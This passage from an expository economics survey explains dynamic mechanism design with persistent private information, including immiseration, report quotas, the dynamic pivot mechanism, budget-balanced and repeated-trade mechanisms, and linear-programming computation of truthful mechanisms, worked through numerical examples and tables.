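The economic reason is that it takes less consumption to provide incentives to a poor agent. Raising his utility from −13 to −10 takes 0.27 units of consumption, while raising it from −103 to −100 takes 0.03. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, explain that the insurer can insure the agent better in the early periods by putting off strong incentives until he is poor. In a large population, almost everyone ends up destitute while a vanishing minority grows ever richer.

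The result depends on the agent committing to stay in the contract. After one report of low income, his promised utility is −30, which is worse than the −26.6 he would get without insurance, so he would leave if he could. In models where he can leave in any period, promised utility has a lower limit and inequality stays bounded. The result also depends on the shape of utility. Phelan showed in 1998 that if the marginal utility of consumption never falls below some positive level, the agent's utility may instead rise to its upper limit, with each outcome having a positive probability.

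### Persistent types need more than one promise

Now suppose that next period's income equals this period's with probability 0.8, and that incomes after that are independent again. The insurer keeps the contract above. After a report of low income, the agent's utility from next period onward will be −25 if his income is then high and −35 if it is low. An honest low-income agent expects 0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × (−35) = −33, while a high-income agent who lied expects −27.

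The punishment is now too weak, because a high-income agent gets −10 − 9 = −19 if he reports honestly and −5 − 13.5 = −18.5 if he claims to be poor. The insurer cannot detect the problem if she records only the promise to an honest agent, because many different terms are worth −33 to him but differ in value to a liar.

Fernandes and Phelan (2000) therefore had the designer track the utility promised to an agent who reported honestly and, for each other type he might have had, what the same terms are worth to an agent of that type who lied. In the example these are −33 and −27. Bloedel and colleagues use an equivalent list with one promise for each current type, here −25 and −35. These promises are the agent's onward utilities, so the recursion and the truth-telling constraint take the same form as in the contracts with prices. The designer must also remember the last report, which determines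 the probability she assigns to each type.

The insurer can repair the contract by narrowing the gap between the two promises after a low report, from −25 and −35 to −26.33 and −34.67. An honest low-income agent still expects −33, but a liar now expects −28 and no longer gains. To do this, the insurer must give an agent who reports a low income twice in a row more consumption in the second period (1.37 units instead of 1.18) and a lower promise afterward (−42.25 instead of −37.5). This is only one possible repair, but Bloedel and colleagues find the same pattern in the cheapest contracts they compute. After several low reports in a row, the insurer gives a low-income agent more utility now than a high-income one, and the low-income agent's promise falls fast.

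Not every list of promises is possible. If a higher type today makes a higher type tomorrow more likely, the promise to a higher type must exceed the promise to a lower one, because the higher type can always claim to be the lower type and consume more than the lower type would.

The list of promised utilities grows with the number of types, so it is of little use with a continuum of types. Kapička (2013) and others replace it with two numbers, the promised utility and its slope. The slope measures how much more the same terms would be worth to an agent whose previous type had been slightly higher. The envelope formula gives this slope, so the method fails wherever the first-order approach does.

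### Does persistence reverse the drift?

*Persistent Private Information* (Williams, 2011) applies the slope method in continuous time to an agent with exponential utility whose income moves without jumps. In the solution, the agent's consumption tends to rise over time and his utility approaches its upper limit, the opposite of immiseration. Williams traced the difference partly to continuous time. A sudden jump in reported income would expose a lie, so the agent can influence only later changes in his reported income, and his consumption today does not depend on today's report.

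Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2023), in *Persistent Private Information Revisited*, dispute this conclusion. Williams assumes in his proofs that an agent who has understated his income can never correct the lie, which excludes every one-shot deviation. He also sets no limit on how fast lies may grow, and without one the agent gains by lying under the proposed contract. The most serious problem is that the contract is not the cheapest one unless income shocks are permanent.

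To show this, they point out that Williams's contract gives the agent what he would get by saving and borrowing on his own at the market interest rate. He would then raise his consumption by r/(r + λ) for each extra unit of income, where r is the interest rate he earns and λ is the speed at which his income returns to its average. With r = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, his consumption changes by 0.20 of each shock. If the insurer taxes his savings so that he earns only 0.04, it changes by 0.17. A small tax therefore insures him better while distorting his saving very little, which lowers the insurer's cost of giving him the same utility. If shocks are permanent, λ is zero and his consumption changes by the full shock at any interest rate, so the tax has no benefit. In that case Williams's contract is optimal, but it provides no insurance.

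The cheapest contract for Williams's model with temporary shocks is still unknown. The 2025 paper by Bloedel and colleagues shows that promised utility again falls without bound in the long run for a different class of processes, which have finitely many types and allow any type to change to any other in one step. The result requires technical conditions on the cost function and assumes that the agent can understate his income but not overstate it. The proof does not use the first-order approach.

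Their proof follows the marginal cost of raising the promises to all types by the same amount. Such a change does not affect anyone's reason to lie, so this cost is again a martingale. The difficult step is to show that the martingale keeps changing, since with persistent types the designer can also punish a liar by changing the gap between promises. They concentrate on the periods after a report of the highest income. No higher type could have made that report falsely, so the designer has no reason to distort the terms that follow it, and the argument for independent types applies. The agent keeps returning to the highest income, so the result extends to the other periods.

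In their simulations with two income levels, greater persistence slows the decline in average consumption for the first few periods and then speeds it up. With persistence, the order of past incomes also matters. At a persistence of 0.8, an agent who has had three high and three low incomes and now has another low one is about twice as badly off if the low incomes came first. They suspect that immiseration depends on whether impulse responses fade to zero, which happens in their model but not under permanent shocks. They have not proved this for processes with a continuum of types.

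### Quotas on reports

Suppose the designer cannot pay or charge the buyer in the running example. He values one unit of a good at 3 or 2 with equal probability, and for now his values are independent across periods. A unit costs the designer 2.5, so she wants to supply him only when his value is high. A price of 2.5 would achieve this. Without prices, a buyer who is asked only once always claims a high value.

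Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proposed quotas for agents who face many copies of the same decision. Here, the designer could require the buyer to report a high value in exactly half of the periods. A false high report today then uses up one he could have made later. If he does not discount the future, he does best by telling the truth until the quota forces him to lie, because a unit is worth 3 to him in a high period and only 2 in a low one. Forced lies become rarer as the number of periods grows.

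| Number of periods under one quota | Share of reports that are false | Surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 12.3% | 0.188 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.230 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.244 |
| A price of 2.5, for comparison | 0% | 0.250 |

The buyer must also be patient. If there are two periods and his value is low in the first, he can take a unit worth 2 now or save his claim for the next period, when a unit will be worth 2.5 to him on average. He tells the truth only if his discount factor is at least 0.8.

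### Lies that leave the frequencies unchanged

Over a long relationship, the designer can compare the frequency of each report with the known probability of each type. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, call a plan of lying undetectable if the two match. If σ(j|i) is the probability that type i reports j, this means that for every type j

Σ_i f(i) σ(j|i) = f(j)

To go undetected, a buyer who claims a high value in a tenth of his low periods must also claim a low value in a tenth of his high periods. Under the designer's rule, each such exchange gains him a unit worth 2 and loses him one worth 3, so no undetectable lie is profitable, although a buyer asked only once would lie. Under a rule that supplies him only in low-value periods, the same exchange would be profitable because he would gain a unit worth 3 and lose one worth 2.

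Doval and Smolin cite a result by Rahman (2024) that a rule passes this test exactly when it is cyclically monotone, meaning that no reshuffling of the allocations among the types would raise their total value. Rochet showed in 1987 that these are the rules that payments can make truthful in a single period with quasilinear utility. With a sufficiently patient agent and independent types, a designer without money can therefore implement the same allocations as one who can charge, though she collects no revenue.

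Doval and Smolin prove that an infinitely patient agent can be kept honest in this way. Their mechanism runs in blocks of random length. In the first part of a block, the agent's own reports determine the allocation. If the frequencies of those reports differ from the required ones, the mechanism generates artificial reports in the second part until the frequencies are right on average. If the agent ever refuses to take part, he gets his outside option forever, so he needs to gain only on average over his types, not for each type.

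They mainly study a designer with private information, which the agent can learn from how she treats him. For example, a seller knows whether demand is high or low, and each is equally likely. A buyer values the good at 1 with probability 2/3 if demand is high and 1/3 if it is low, and at 1/2 otherwise. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.50 when it is high. A buyer with a value of 1 thinks high demand has probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1, while a buyer with a value of 1/2 expects to pay 1/2, so in a single sale the seller takes the whole surplus.

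If the seller uses the same rule repeatedly while demand stays the same, the buyer learns from his first purchase which price he faces, and he never buys again if it is 1.50. The agent must therefore be willing to accept the rule and report truthfully given everything he eventually learns from it. A designer who can also condition on past reports has to deter only lies she cannot detect, but Doval and Smolin show that conditioning on past reports does not help her hide what she knows.

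### Matching transitions as well

Checking only how often the buyer reports each value is a weak test when values are persistent. Suppose the buyer's value stays the same with probability 0.8, and the designer gives him a unit only when his value has just turned from low to high. An honest buyer qualifies in one period out of ten, while a buyer who alternates between the two reports has the right frequencies and qualifies in one period out of two. The alternating buyer's reports change every period, while an honest buyer's change in one period out of five, so the designer can detect the misreporting by counting transitions.

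Escobar and Toikka (2013) use a statistical test of players' reports in repeated games where each player's type follows a Markov process, and show that sufficiently patient players can achieve nearly efficient outcomes. Renou and Tomala (2015) study which rules a designer can implement when agents can tell any lie that reproduces the statistics of honest reports.

Some lies always satisfy the report quotas. The buyer can ignore his value and report a made-up sequence with the right transition probabilities, or report last period's value instead of this period's. In the example, he can also report the opposite of the truth in every period, because both values are equally persistent. If the designer supplies a unit after every high report, none of these lies helps him. A unit is worth 3 on average to an honest buyer, 2.8 to one who reports a period late, 2.5 to one who makes up his reports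 and 2 to one who always reports the opposite.

### Supplying a good without money

A quota works well when the agent is patient, but it is not optimal when the agent discounts the future. Guo and Hörner (2020) solve for the best mechanism without payments when the agent's value follows a two-state Markov process. Their method again uses promised utility.

Suppose the buyer in the running example has values that are independent across periods and a discount factor of 0.9. Receiving a unit in every period is worth 25 to him in total, and receiving one only when his value is high is worth 15. If his promised utility is 15, it falls to 13.89 for the next period when he claims a unit and rises to 16.11 when he does not. The difference of 2.22 is worth 2 today, the same as a unit is worth to him when his value is low, so he is willing to forgo the unit then and claims it when his value is high.

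If the current promise is v, next period's average promise is (v − 1.5)/0.9, so a promise below 15 tends to fall further and one above 15 tends to rise. Eventually the buyer either gets the good forever, whatever his value, or never gets it again. Both outcomes are inefficient, but the designer has no other way to reward honest reports in the early periods.

Near zero, an extra unit of promised utility raises total surplus by 1/6, because the designer can deliver it by supplying a high-value buyer, which gives the buyer 3 and adds 0.5 to surplus. Near the maximum, an extra unit lowers surplus by 1/4, because the designer has to supply a low-value buyer, which gives the buyer 2 and reduces surplus by 0.5. The designer starts from the promise that maximises surplus, where the marginal effect is zero. Because the marginal effect is a martingale, its expected value must remain zero. The buyer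 therefore has a 0.6 probability of ending up with nothing and a 0.4 probability of ending up with permanent supply.

Guo and Hörner describe the promise as a number of units that the agent may claim in a row without having to justify them. In the example, a promise of 15 is worth about as much as a unit in each of the next 8.7 periods. The run gets shorter when he claims a unit and longer when he declines one.

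## Several agents reporting at once

Most of the contracts so far had a single agent, whose payoff depended on his own reports and on chance. When several agents report to the same designer, each agent's payoff also depends on what the others report. Whether reporting truthfully is his best choice then depends on what he believes about the other agents, and he learns about them from the decisions and payments he observes.

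### What one agent's report tells another

Suppose two partners, A and B, own a machine that only one of them can use at a time. They share it for two periods without discounting. In each period, using it is worth either 3 (high) or 2 (low) to each partner. Each partner's value is equally likely to be high or low in the first period and stays the same in the second with probability 0.8. The partners' values are independent. The efficient rule gives the machine to the partner with the higher value. In a tie it goes to B, so A uses the machine only when he reports high and B reports low.

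In a one-period version, the designer charges A a fee of 1 for reporting high, whether or not he gets the machine. A expects B's value to be low half the time. If A's value is high, reporting high gives him 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If his value is low, reporting high gives him 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Reporting low gives him 0 in either case, so he is willing to tell the truth.

In the second period, the same fee works only if A does not know what B reported in the first.

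| What A knows of B's first report | Chance that B is now low | High A's payoff from reporting high | Low A's payoff from reporting high |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| it was low | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| it was high | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

If A knows that B reported low, he claims a high value whatever his true value is, and if he knows that B reported high, he claims a low one. The designer could keep B's report secret, but the first-period decision may reveal it. If A reported high and did not get the machine, B must have reported high too.

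### Three standards of truthfulness

The weakest standard requires truthful reporting to be optimal given an agent's beliefs about the others. Pavan and colleagues call it perfect Bayesian incentive compatibility and place two restrictions on those beliefs. The agent always believes that the others have reported truthfully. His beliefs depend only on his own reports and what he has observed, not on his true types, so they are the same whether his reports were true or false.

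Pavan and colleagues also assume that an agent's new type depends only on his own past types and on decisions he has observed. Without this independence, the designer could check the agents' reports against each other and might leave the agents no rent, as Crémer and McLean showed for static mechanisms in the 1980s.

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, use a stronger standard, periodic ex post incentive compatibility. Honesty must be optimal for each agent whatever the history and the others' current types, as long as the others are honest. The fee of 1 fails this test, but a charge of 2 that A pays only when he takes the machine from a low B passes it. A high A then gains 1 whenever he gets the machine and a low A would gain nothing, so nothing A could learn about B's current type gives him a reason to lie. The standard is called "periodic" because an agent may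 still regret a report after learning something in a later period.

The strongest standard is dominant strategies, under which honesty is optimal whatever reporting plans the others follow, including dishonest ones. Some static mechanisms meet this standard, but over several periods other agents can base their later reports on an agent's earlier ones. Suppose A's value is high in both periods and he faces the charge of 2. B plans to report high in the first period, then low in the second only if A reported low in the first. A never gets the machine if he is honest, but if he reports low in the first period, he gets it in the second and gains 1. B may have no good reason to follow this plan, but dominance requires A's honesty to be optimal against every plan. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that, partly for this reason, efficient dynamic mechanisms do not generally have dominant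 strategies, although their static counterparts do.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Suppose the designer wants the efficient decision in every period and does not care about profit. Let W be the largest expected surplus that all agents together can obtain from now on, and let W₋ᵢ be the largest that the others could obtain without agent i. Agent i's marginal contribution is W − W₋ᵢ. After every history, Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism makes each agent's expected utility from then on equal to his marginal contribution.

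To achieve this, the designer charges each agent for what his presence costs the others in the current period:

payment of i = [others' surplus today without i − others' surplus today with i] + δ × [others' onward surplus after the decision without i − others' onward surplus after the actual decision]

Both onward surpluses are values of W₋ᵢ in the next period. The static pivot mechanism, which Green and Laffont described in 1977, includes only the first bracket. The second appears because today's decision can change what is available or known tomorrow.

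To see why honesty is optimal, suppose agent i reports r today and the truth afterwards, while the others are honest. After substituting the payment, his expected utility is

[surplus of all agents if today's decision follows r and later decisions are efficient] − W₋ᵢ

Agent i's report does not affect W₋ᵢ. The first term is largest when today's decision is efficient for the true types, and an honest report produces that decision. This holds whatever the other agents' current types are, so the mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible. When the designer allocates goods, agent i's marginal contribution is never negative, because she could always serve the others as if he were absent. He therefore has no reason to leave in any period.

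### Two bidders for a good sold twice

A designer sells one unit of a good in each of two periods, without discounting. An experienced bidder knows that a unit is worth 2.20 to him. A newcomer has never used the good. It is worth 3 or 1 to him with equal probability, so 2 on average, and he finds out which only by using it.

If the experienced bidder gets both units, the surplus is 4.40. If the newcomer tries the good first, the expected surplus in the first period is 2. He gets the second unit if he turns out to value the good at 3, and the experienced bidder gets it if the newcomer values it at 1. Total expected surplus is 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.20 = 4.60, so the designer should give the first unit to the bidder who currently expects to value it less.

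| | Period 1 | Period 2, if the newcomer's value is 3 | Period 2, if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the good | newcomer | newcomer | experienced bidder |
| Price | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Newcomer's expected utility | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Experienced bidder's utility | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

The newcomer expects −0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.20 overall, which equals his marginal contribution of 4.60 − 4.40. The experienced bidder expects 0.60, which also equals his marginal contribution, because without him the newcomer would take both units for an expected surplus of 4.

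The experienced bidder could win the first unit by claiming it is worth 2.50 to him. He would pay 2 for it and 2 again for the second, gaining 0.40 instead of 0.60. His loss of 0.20 equals the reduction in total surplus caused by his lie. Periodic ex post truthfulness does not rule out regret after later information arrives. If the good turns out to be worth 1 to the newcomer, he has lost 1.20 on the trial and wishes he had reported a lower expectation, but he could not have known this when he reported.

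With two bidders, the winner pays the other's current expected value. With more bidders, the winner pays more than the highest rival's expected value, because without the winner the designer could give the object to one rival and switch to another if the first one's value turned out lower than expected. The price stays the same for as long as one bidder keeps winning, since nobody learns anything new about the others.

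Agents sometimes pay even when they get nothing. Bergemann and Välimäki describe a single object that the designer can allocate only once, to a bidder with a known value or to one who will learn his value next period. Suppose the first values it at 0.5, the second will value it at 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting yields an expected 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which beats the 0.5 from allocating now. Either bidder alone would have received the object at once, so each pays 0.05 for delaying the other.

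When agents queue for a shared facility, however, prices can be far lower than in a one-time auction. Suppose three tasks are worth 10, 8 and 5, the facility completes one per period, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The agent with the most valuable task delays each of the other two by one period, which reduces their combined present value by 1.25. He pays that amount, whereas he would pay 8 in an auction for a single slot.

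The agents' payments are never negative, so the designer needs no outside money. An efficient plan remains efficient as time passes, so she only has to commit to the current period's payments, whereas a profit-maximising seller has to commit to the whole contract. But she needs to know the transition probabilities of every agent's type, because the efficient decision depends on them.

Other efficient mechanisms can move payments to different dates. Bergemann and Välimäki rule these out by requiring that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive anything. If the possible types are varied enough, their mechanism is then the only efficient one that satisfies the periodic ex post constraints for truthful reporting and participation. For example, a designer who cut today's price and raised tomorrow's would charge too little to a bidder who wants the good only today.

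A seller can also use the dynamic pivot mechanism to maximise revenue. In *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*, Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2018) do this for a class of repeated auctions by running the mechanism on suitably transformed values.

### Balancing the budget among the agents

The pivot mechanism usually collects money. Two partners who share a machine don't want to give that money to an outsider, so they would prefer payments that add up to zero.

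Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, start from a mechanism with the opposite problem. The designer pays each agent the others' surplus in every period. Each agent's own surplus plus this payment equals the total surplus, so everyone wants the efficient decision and reports honestly, even if the agents' types are correlated. But with two partners, the payments add up to the whole surplus each period, on top of what the machine produces. In the example, they cost the designer 2.75 per period on average.

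The usual static solution comes from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979). Each agent receives the surplus that the others can expect given his report, and the others pay for it. In the one-period machine example, A pays B 1 for reporting high, and B pays A 1.5 for reporting high. Neither partner can influence what he receives, and the budget balances.

Over two periods this solution fails. A's fee of 1 is right only if he thinks B is equally likely to be high or low, and by the second period he may have learned otherwise from B's first report. The designer could keep A honest in the second period by changing the fee to 1.60 if B first reported low and 0.40 if he first reported high. But A pays this fee to B, so B now has a reason to report low in the first period. A will be high in the second period with probability 0.5, so a false report of low raises B's expected income from the fee by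 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.60. Before this change, a high B was indifferent between the two reports, so he now lies.

Athey and Segal correct the payments by paying each agent for the change his report makes in the others' expected surplus. In the example, A still pays 1.60 or 0.40 for a high report in the second period, but B refunds in advance the fee he should expect A to pay, given A's first report. Suppose both reported low in the first period. A's fee for a high report is then 1.60, and he is high with probability 0.2, so the refund is 0.2 × 1.60 = 0.32. A pays 1.28 net if he reports high and receives 0.32 if he reports low, so his average payment is 0.2 × 1.28 − 0.8 × 0.32 = 0. If B had reported high, the amounts would be smaller but would still average zero, so B gains nothing by manipulating them.

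The refund changes A's incentives in the first period because reporting high then raises his expected refund by 0.60. His first-period fee for a high report must therefore be 1.60 instead of 1. A's high report also lowers B's expected surplus in the second period by 0.60, so the fee equals the total change in B's expected surplus.

The same reasoning works in general. If an agent reports honestly, the changes his reports cause in the others' expected surplus average zero, whatever the others reported earlier. The others can therefore finance his payments without gaining a reason to lie. His payments still add up, on average, to the others' surplus minus an amount he cannot influence, so he has the same incentives as when the designer paid him the others' surplus directly.

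Balancing the budget this way makes truthful reporting optimal only in the Bayesian sense, so a partner who learned the other's current value before reporting could again gain by lying. Balanced payments may also make an agent want to quit. Athey and Segal show that the payments can be designed so that agents choose to stay if the horizon is infinite, the agents are patient enough and their current types eventually stop predicting later ones.

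### Repeated trade between a buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism for a single trade between a buyer and a seller can guarantee efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation together if the buyer's possible values and the seller's possible costs overlap and form a continuum.

For example, a buyer values a good at 10 or 1, a seller can produce it at a cost of 9 or 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. They should trade unless the value is 1 and the cost is 9, so the gains from trade are 10, 1, 1 or 0, which average 3. A high-value buyer who claims a value of 1 still trades half the time, and each trade is worth 9 more to him than to a true low-value buyer. The designer must therefore leave him a rent of 4.5 to make him report truthfully. A low-cost seller needs the same rent. The buyer has the high value half the time and the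 seller has the low cost half the time, so the expected rents total 4.5. That exceeds the average gains by 1.5, which somebody else would have to contribute.

Now let them trade in every period forever, with discount factor δ. The expected gains rise to 3/(1 − δ). The designer can charge for later rents in advance, as she did with a single buyer, so she has to leave only the rent that comes from what each side knows at signing. This rent is 4.5/(1 − kδ), where k is the weight on the future gap and equals 0.6 when types persist with probability 0.8. The gains cover the rents if

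δ ≥ 1/(3 − 2k)

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015) give the corresponding condition for a continuum of types in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*. The designer pays each of the two traders the whole gain from trade and charges each an entry fee. Because she pays out the gain twice and trade produces it only once, the fees must cover the expected gain from trade. The highest fee that every type of a trader will accept is the gain his most pessimistic type expects. Efficient trade is therefore possible exactly when the gains expected by the two traders' most pessimistic types add up to at least the average expected gain. This condition fails for a single trade but can hold over many periods, because a trader who has a bad value today may still expect good trades later.

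Under their condition, the budget balances if the traders can leave only at the start; otherwise, an outsider must be willing to bear losses later. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, lets both traders leave in any period and requires their payments to each other to balance in every period. The table applies both conditions to the example.

| Probability that a type stays the same | Lowest discount factor if the budget balances on average at signing | Lowest discount factor if it balances in every period |
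|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible |

The second condition is harder to meet because the traders' first reports change the cost of the rest of the relationship. Suppose types persist with probability 0.8, the discount factor is 0.6 and an intermediary runs the mechanism. At signing, she can expect a profit of 0.47. If the buyer then reports 10 and the seller reports 0, both are likely to be the better type again and to earn rent. The intermediary now expects to lose at least 3.65 on the remaining trades, even though they are more valuable than average, so she would leave if she could.

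Lamba proves that two traders can trade efficiently through an intermediary who must never expect a loss on the rest of the relationship if and only if they can do so with direct payments that balance in every period. In the simplest version with an intermediary, each trader pays a fee every period that depends only on the other's last report, and then the two trade under static pivot payments. In Lamba's numerical example, these fees never exceed about a quarter of the buyer's highest value. A single payment at signing would have to be more than fourteen times the largest fee.

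The intermediary becomes useful when each trader might discover the other's current type before reporting, so that the mechanism has to be periodic ex post truthful. Efficient trade is then possible under the same condition as before, but only with an intermediary. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, had found the same contrast for types that are independent over time. In their setting, a discount factor of one half is enough for efficient trade if the budget has to balance only on average, but if it must balance exactly, the traders can often do no better than a posted price.

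The designer normally gains by showing agents less, but hiding reports can also hurt traders who pay each other directly, because they see the price. If the price must reveal only whether they trade, every trade must happen at the same price. No single price works in the example, where a buyer with value 10 and a seller with cost 9 need a price between 9 and 10, while a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 0 need one between 0 and 1. Lamba concludes that, with direct payments, the traders do best when they can see each other's past reports.

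More frequent trade may not help either. It brings the next trade closer, which has the same effect as greater patience, but it also leaves less time for types to change. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that the second effect can cancel the first. In the example, r is the rate at which the traders discount the future, and λ is the rate at which the influence of today's type fades. If the budget has to balance only on average, frequent trade can be efficient when r is below 2λ. If r is above 2λ, efficient trade is impossible at any frequency.

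Patience may not be enough for efficient trade if the traders also have private information about how their types evolve. A seller may know his long-run average cost, for instance, and this knowledge never becomes outdated. Skrzypacz and Toikka find that efficient trade remains possible if the range of possible processes is small. With enough uncertainty about the process, efficient trade can be impossible even if the traders are almost perfectly patient and their values are independent from one period to the next.

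These results also assume that both traders are present from the start. In *Ready to trade?*, Garrett (2023) lets each trader become available at a random date that only he knows. A trader who is ready can pretend to arrive later, so the designer must leave him enough rent to make him join at once. She must also leave rent to a trader who joins next period, which raises the rent she must offer today, and the same is true at every later date. Under a weak condition on the overlap of values and costs, efficient trade again requires an outside subsidy. The smallest subsidy that suffices is the one she would need to run a separate static mechanism in every period.

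## Computing a truthful mechanism

The formulas for the mechanisms in the previous sections each required some structure, such as types with a natural order or a designer who wants only efficiency. Many problems lack such structure, including the earlier example of a company that manages a research group through the group's own reports. For such problems, Zhang and Conitzer use a computer to choose a decision for every possible history.

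### The finite model

The model has a fixed number of periods and finite sets of types and actions. In each period, the agent observes his type and reports one, and the designer chooses an action. The next type depends on the current type and the action. Each party's value can be any function of the action and the agent's type. A history records the actions as well as the reports.

The designer may choose her action by lottery, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Open problem* that without lotteries, finding the mechanism with the highest welfare is NP-hard even with one agent, one period and no payments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. With lotteries, the unknowns are probabilities, and the one-period problem becomes a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits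 on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

### Making the constraints linear

With several periods, lotteries alone are not enough. Onward utility multiplies the probability of today's action by the probabilities of later ones, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Zhang and Conitzer avoid these products by choosing different unknowns. Let x(h,i,a) be the overall probability, seen from the start, that an honest agent reaches history h, has type i and receives action a. If f(k|i,a) is the probability that type k follows type i and action a, these unknowns must satisfy

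Σ_b x((h,i,a),k,b) = f(k|i,a) × x(h,i,a)

where (h,i,a) is the history h with the report i and the action a added. Let V(h,i) be the agent's onward utility multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, and let y(h,i) be his payment multiplied by the same probability. If v(i,a) is the value of action a to type i, then without discounting

V(h,i) = Σ_a v(i,a) x(h,i,a) − y(h,i) + Σ_a Σ_k V((h,i,a),k)

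All the terms are now linear. A single lie gives an agent of type i the terms meant for type j, but his next type still depends on i. His utility, multiplied by the probability of reaching h with type j, is

L(h,i,j) = Σ_a v(i,a) x(h,j,a) − y(h,j) + Σ_a Σ_k [f(k|i,a)/f(k|j,a)] V((h,j,a),k)

The ratio in brackets is a known number, so this expression is linear too. Truth-telling requires

V(h,i)/f(i) ≥ L(h,i,j)/f(j)

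where f(i) and f(j) are the probabilities of the two types given the last type and action in h. Types follow a Markov process, so ruling out these single lies is enough. The program contains the constraints against large lies as well as small ones, so it also gives the right answer when the first-order approach fails.

Dynamic IR adds the constraint V(h,i) ≥ 0 for every history and type. Zhang and Conitzer also consider a weaker requirement, that the sum of V over the first-period types be at least zero, for an agent who decides whether to take part before he knows his first type. Participation at signing instead requires V to be at least zero for each first-period type. If the agent cannot refuse at all and the designer values money, the program has no optimal solution, because she could charge him without limit.

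The designer can rule out payments by setting every y to zero. She can also set upper and lower limits on each payment, or weight money differently in her objective than the agent does in his. Zhang and Conitzer's basic version allows payments only from the agent to the designer.

### A program with six unknowns

The earlier example of supply without money is small enough to write out in full. A high buyer values a unit at 3 and a low buyer at 2, and each unit costs 2.5 to supply, so supplying a high buyer adds 0.5 to surplus and supplying a low buyer subtracts 0.5. There are two periods, no discounting, and the usual persistence of 0.8.

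In the general program, histories with and without a first unit are separate, which gives 20 probabilities. Supply does not affect the buyer's value here, so six are enough. Let a(H) and a(L) be the probabilities of a unit in the first period after each report, and let b(HL), for example, be the probability of a unit in the second period after a high report and then a low one. The designer maximises

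0.25 a(H) − 0.25 a(L) + 0.20 b(HH) − 0.05 b(HL) + 0.05 b(LH) − 0.20 b(LL)

In the first period, the high buyer and the low buyer tell the truth if

3a(H) + 2.4b(HH) + 0.4b(HL) ≥ 3a(L) + 2.4b(LH) + 0.4b(LL)

2a(L) + 0.6b(LH) + 1.6b(LL) ≥ 2a(H) + 0.6b(HH) + 1.6b(HL)

In the second period, both types want the unit and nothing comes afterwards, so the four constraints reduce to b(HH) = b(HL) and b(LH) = b(LL). All six unknowns must lie between 0 and 1.

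In the best mechanism, a buyer who reports high gets a unit now and nothing later. A buyer who reports low gets nothing now and a unit in the second period with probability 10/11. That unit is worth 2.2 on average to an honest low buyer, so a 10/11 chance of getting it is worth exactly the 2 he gives up by reporting low. Guaranteeing him the unit would give him more than he needs, and each unit promised to him loses 0.3 of surplus on average because his value will probably still be low.

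| What the designer can do | Expected surplus over two periods |
|---|---|
| See the buyer's value, or charge 2.50 per unit | 0.50 |
| Use lotteries and past reports, without payments | 0.114 |
| Use past reports, without lotteries or payments | 0.10 |
| Use lotteries, without past reports or payments | 0 |

If the two values were independent, the best mechanism without payments would yield 0.25. Promising a later unit is a more wasteful way to reward honesty when values persist.

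### Long horizons

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of periods. With two types and two actions, the program has 20 probabilities x for two periods, 1,364 for five and about 1.4 million for ten. Zhang and Conitzer's algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time only if the number of periods is fixed.

They also prove that, for long horizons, it is NP-hard to guarantee the designer even slightly more than 7/8 of the best achievable utility. A mechanism too long to write out might still have a short description, such as a program that computes each decision when needed, but the theorem also rules out finding such descriptions efficiently.

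The proof translates MAX-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a mechanism design problem. MAX-SAT gives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and asks for the truth values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. In the mechanism, the designer sets one variable to true or false in each period. One condition is drawn at random, and only the agent sees it. The designer earns 1 the first time a setting satisfies that condition. The agent's interests are exactly opposed to hers, so his reports cannot help her, and she loses nothing by fixing all the truth values in advance. Her expected utility is then the share of conditions they satisfy. Håstad showed in 2001 that approximating the largest possible share to within a factor better than 7/8 is NP-hard.

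This hardness result is for the worst case and comes from allowing arbitrary values and transitions. Battaglini's two-type contract, by contrast, has a short description for any horizon.

### Forgetting the past, and agents who ignore the future

Without private information, a designer who plans over a Markov process needs to know only the current period and type. A truthful mechanism may also have to use past reports. In the two-period example above, a mechanism that ignores them earns nothing, because only the second period can reward a buyer for reporting a low value in the first.

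Zhang and Conitzer prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for both patient agents and myopic ones, who care only about the current period. In their example for a myopic agent, the agent has one of n equally likely types, which never changes. Neither side earns anything in the first period. In the second, the designer earns 1 if her action matches the type, and the agent earns 1 if it does not. The designer can earn 1 by asking for the type in the first period, when the agent has no reason to lie. If she ignores that report in the second period, she has to rely on an agent who now wants to mislead her, and she earns at most 1/n.

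The paper's printed example for a patient agent does not work. An agent who misreports his first type gains 1 at once and usually loses nothing later, so the mechanism is not truthful. The claim still holds without payments, as the two-period example shows. The paper also proves that the best history-free mechanism is NP-hard to approximate within any factor above 7/8.

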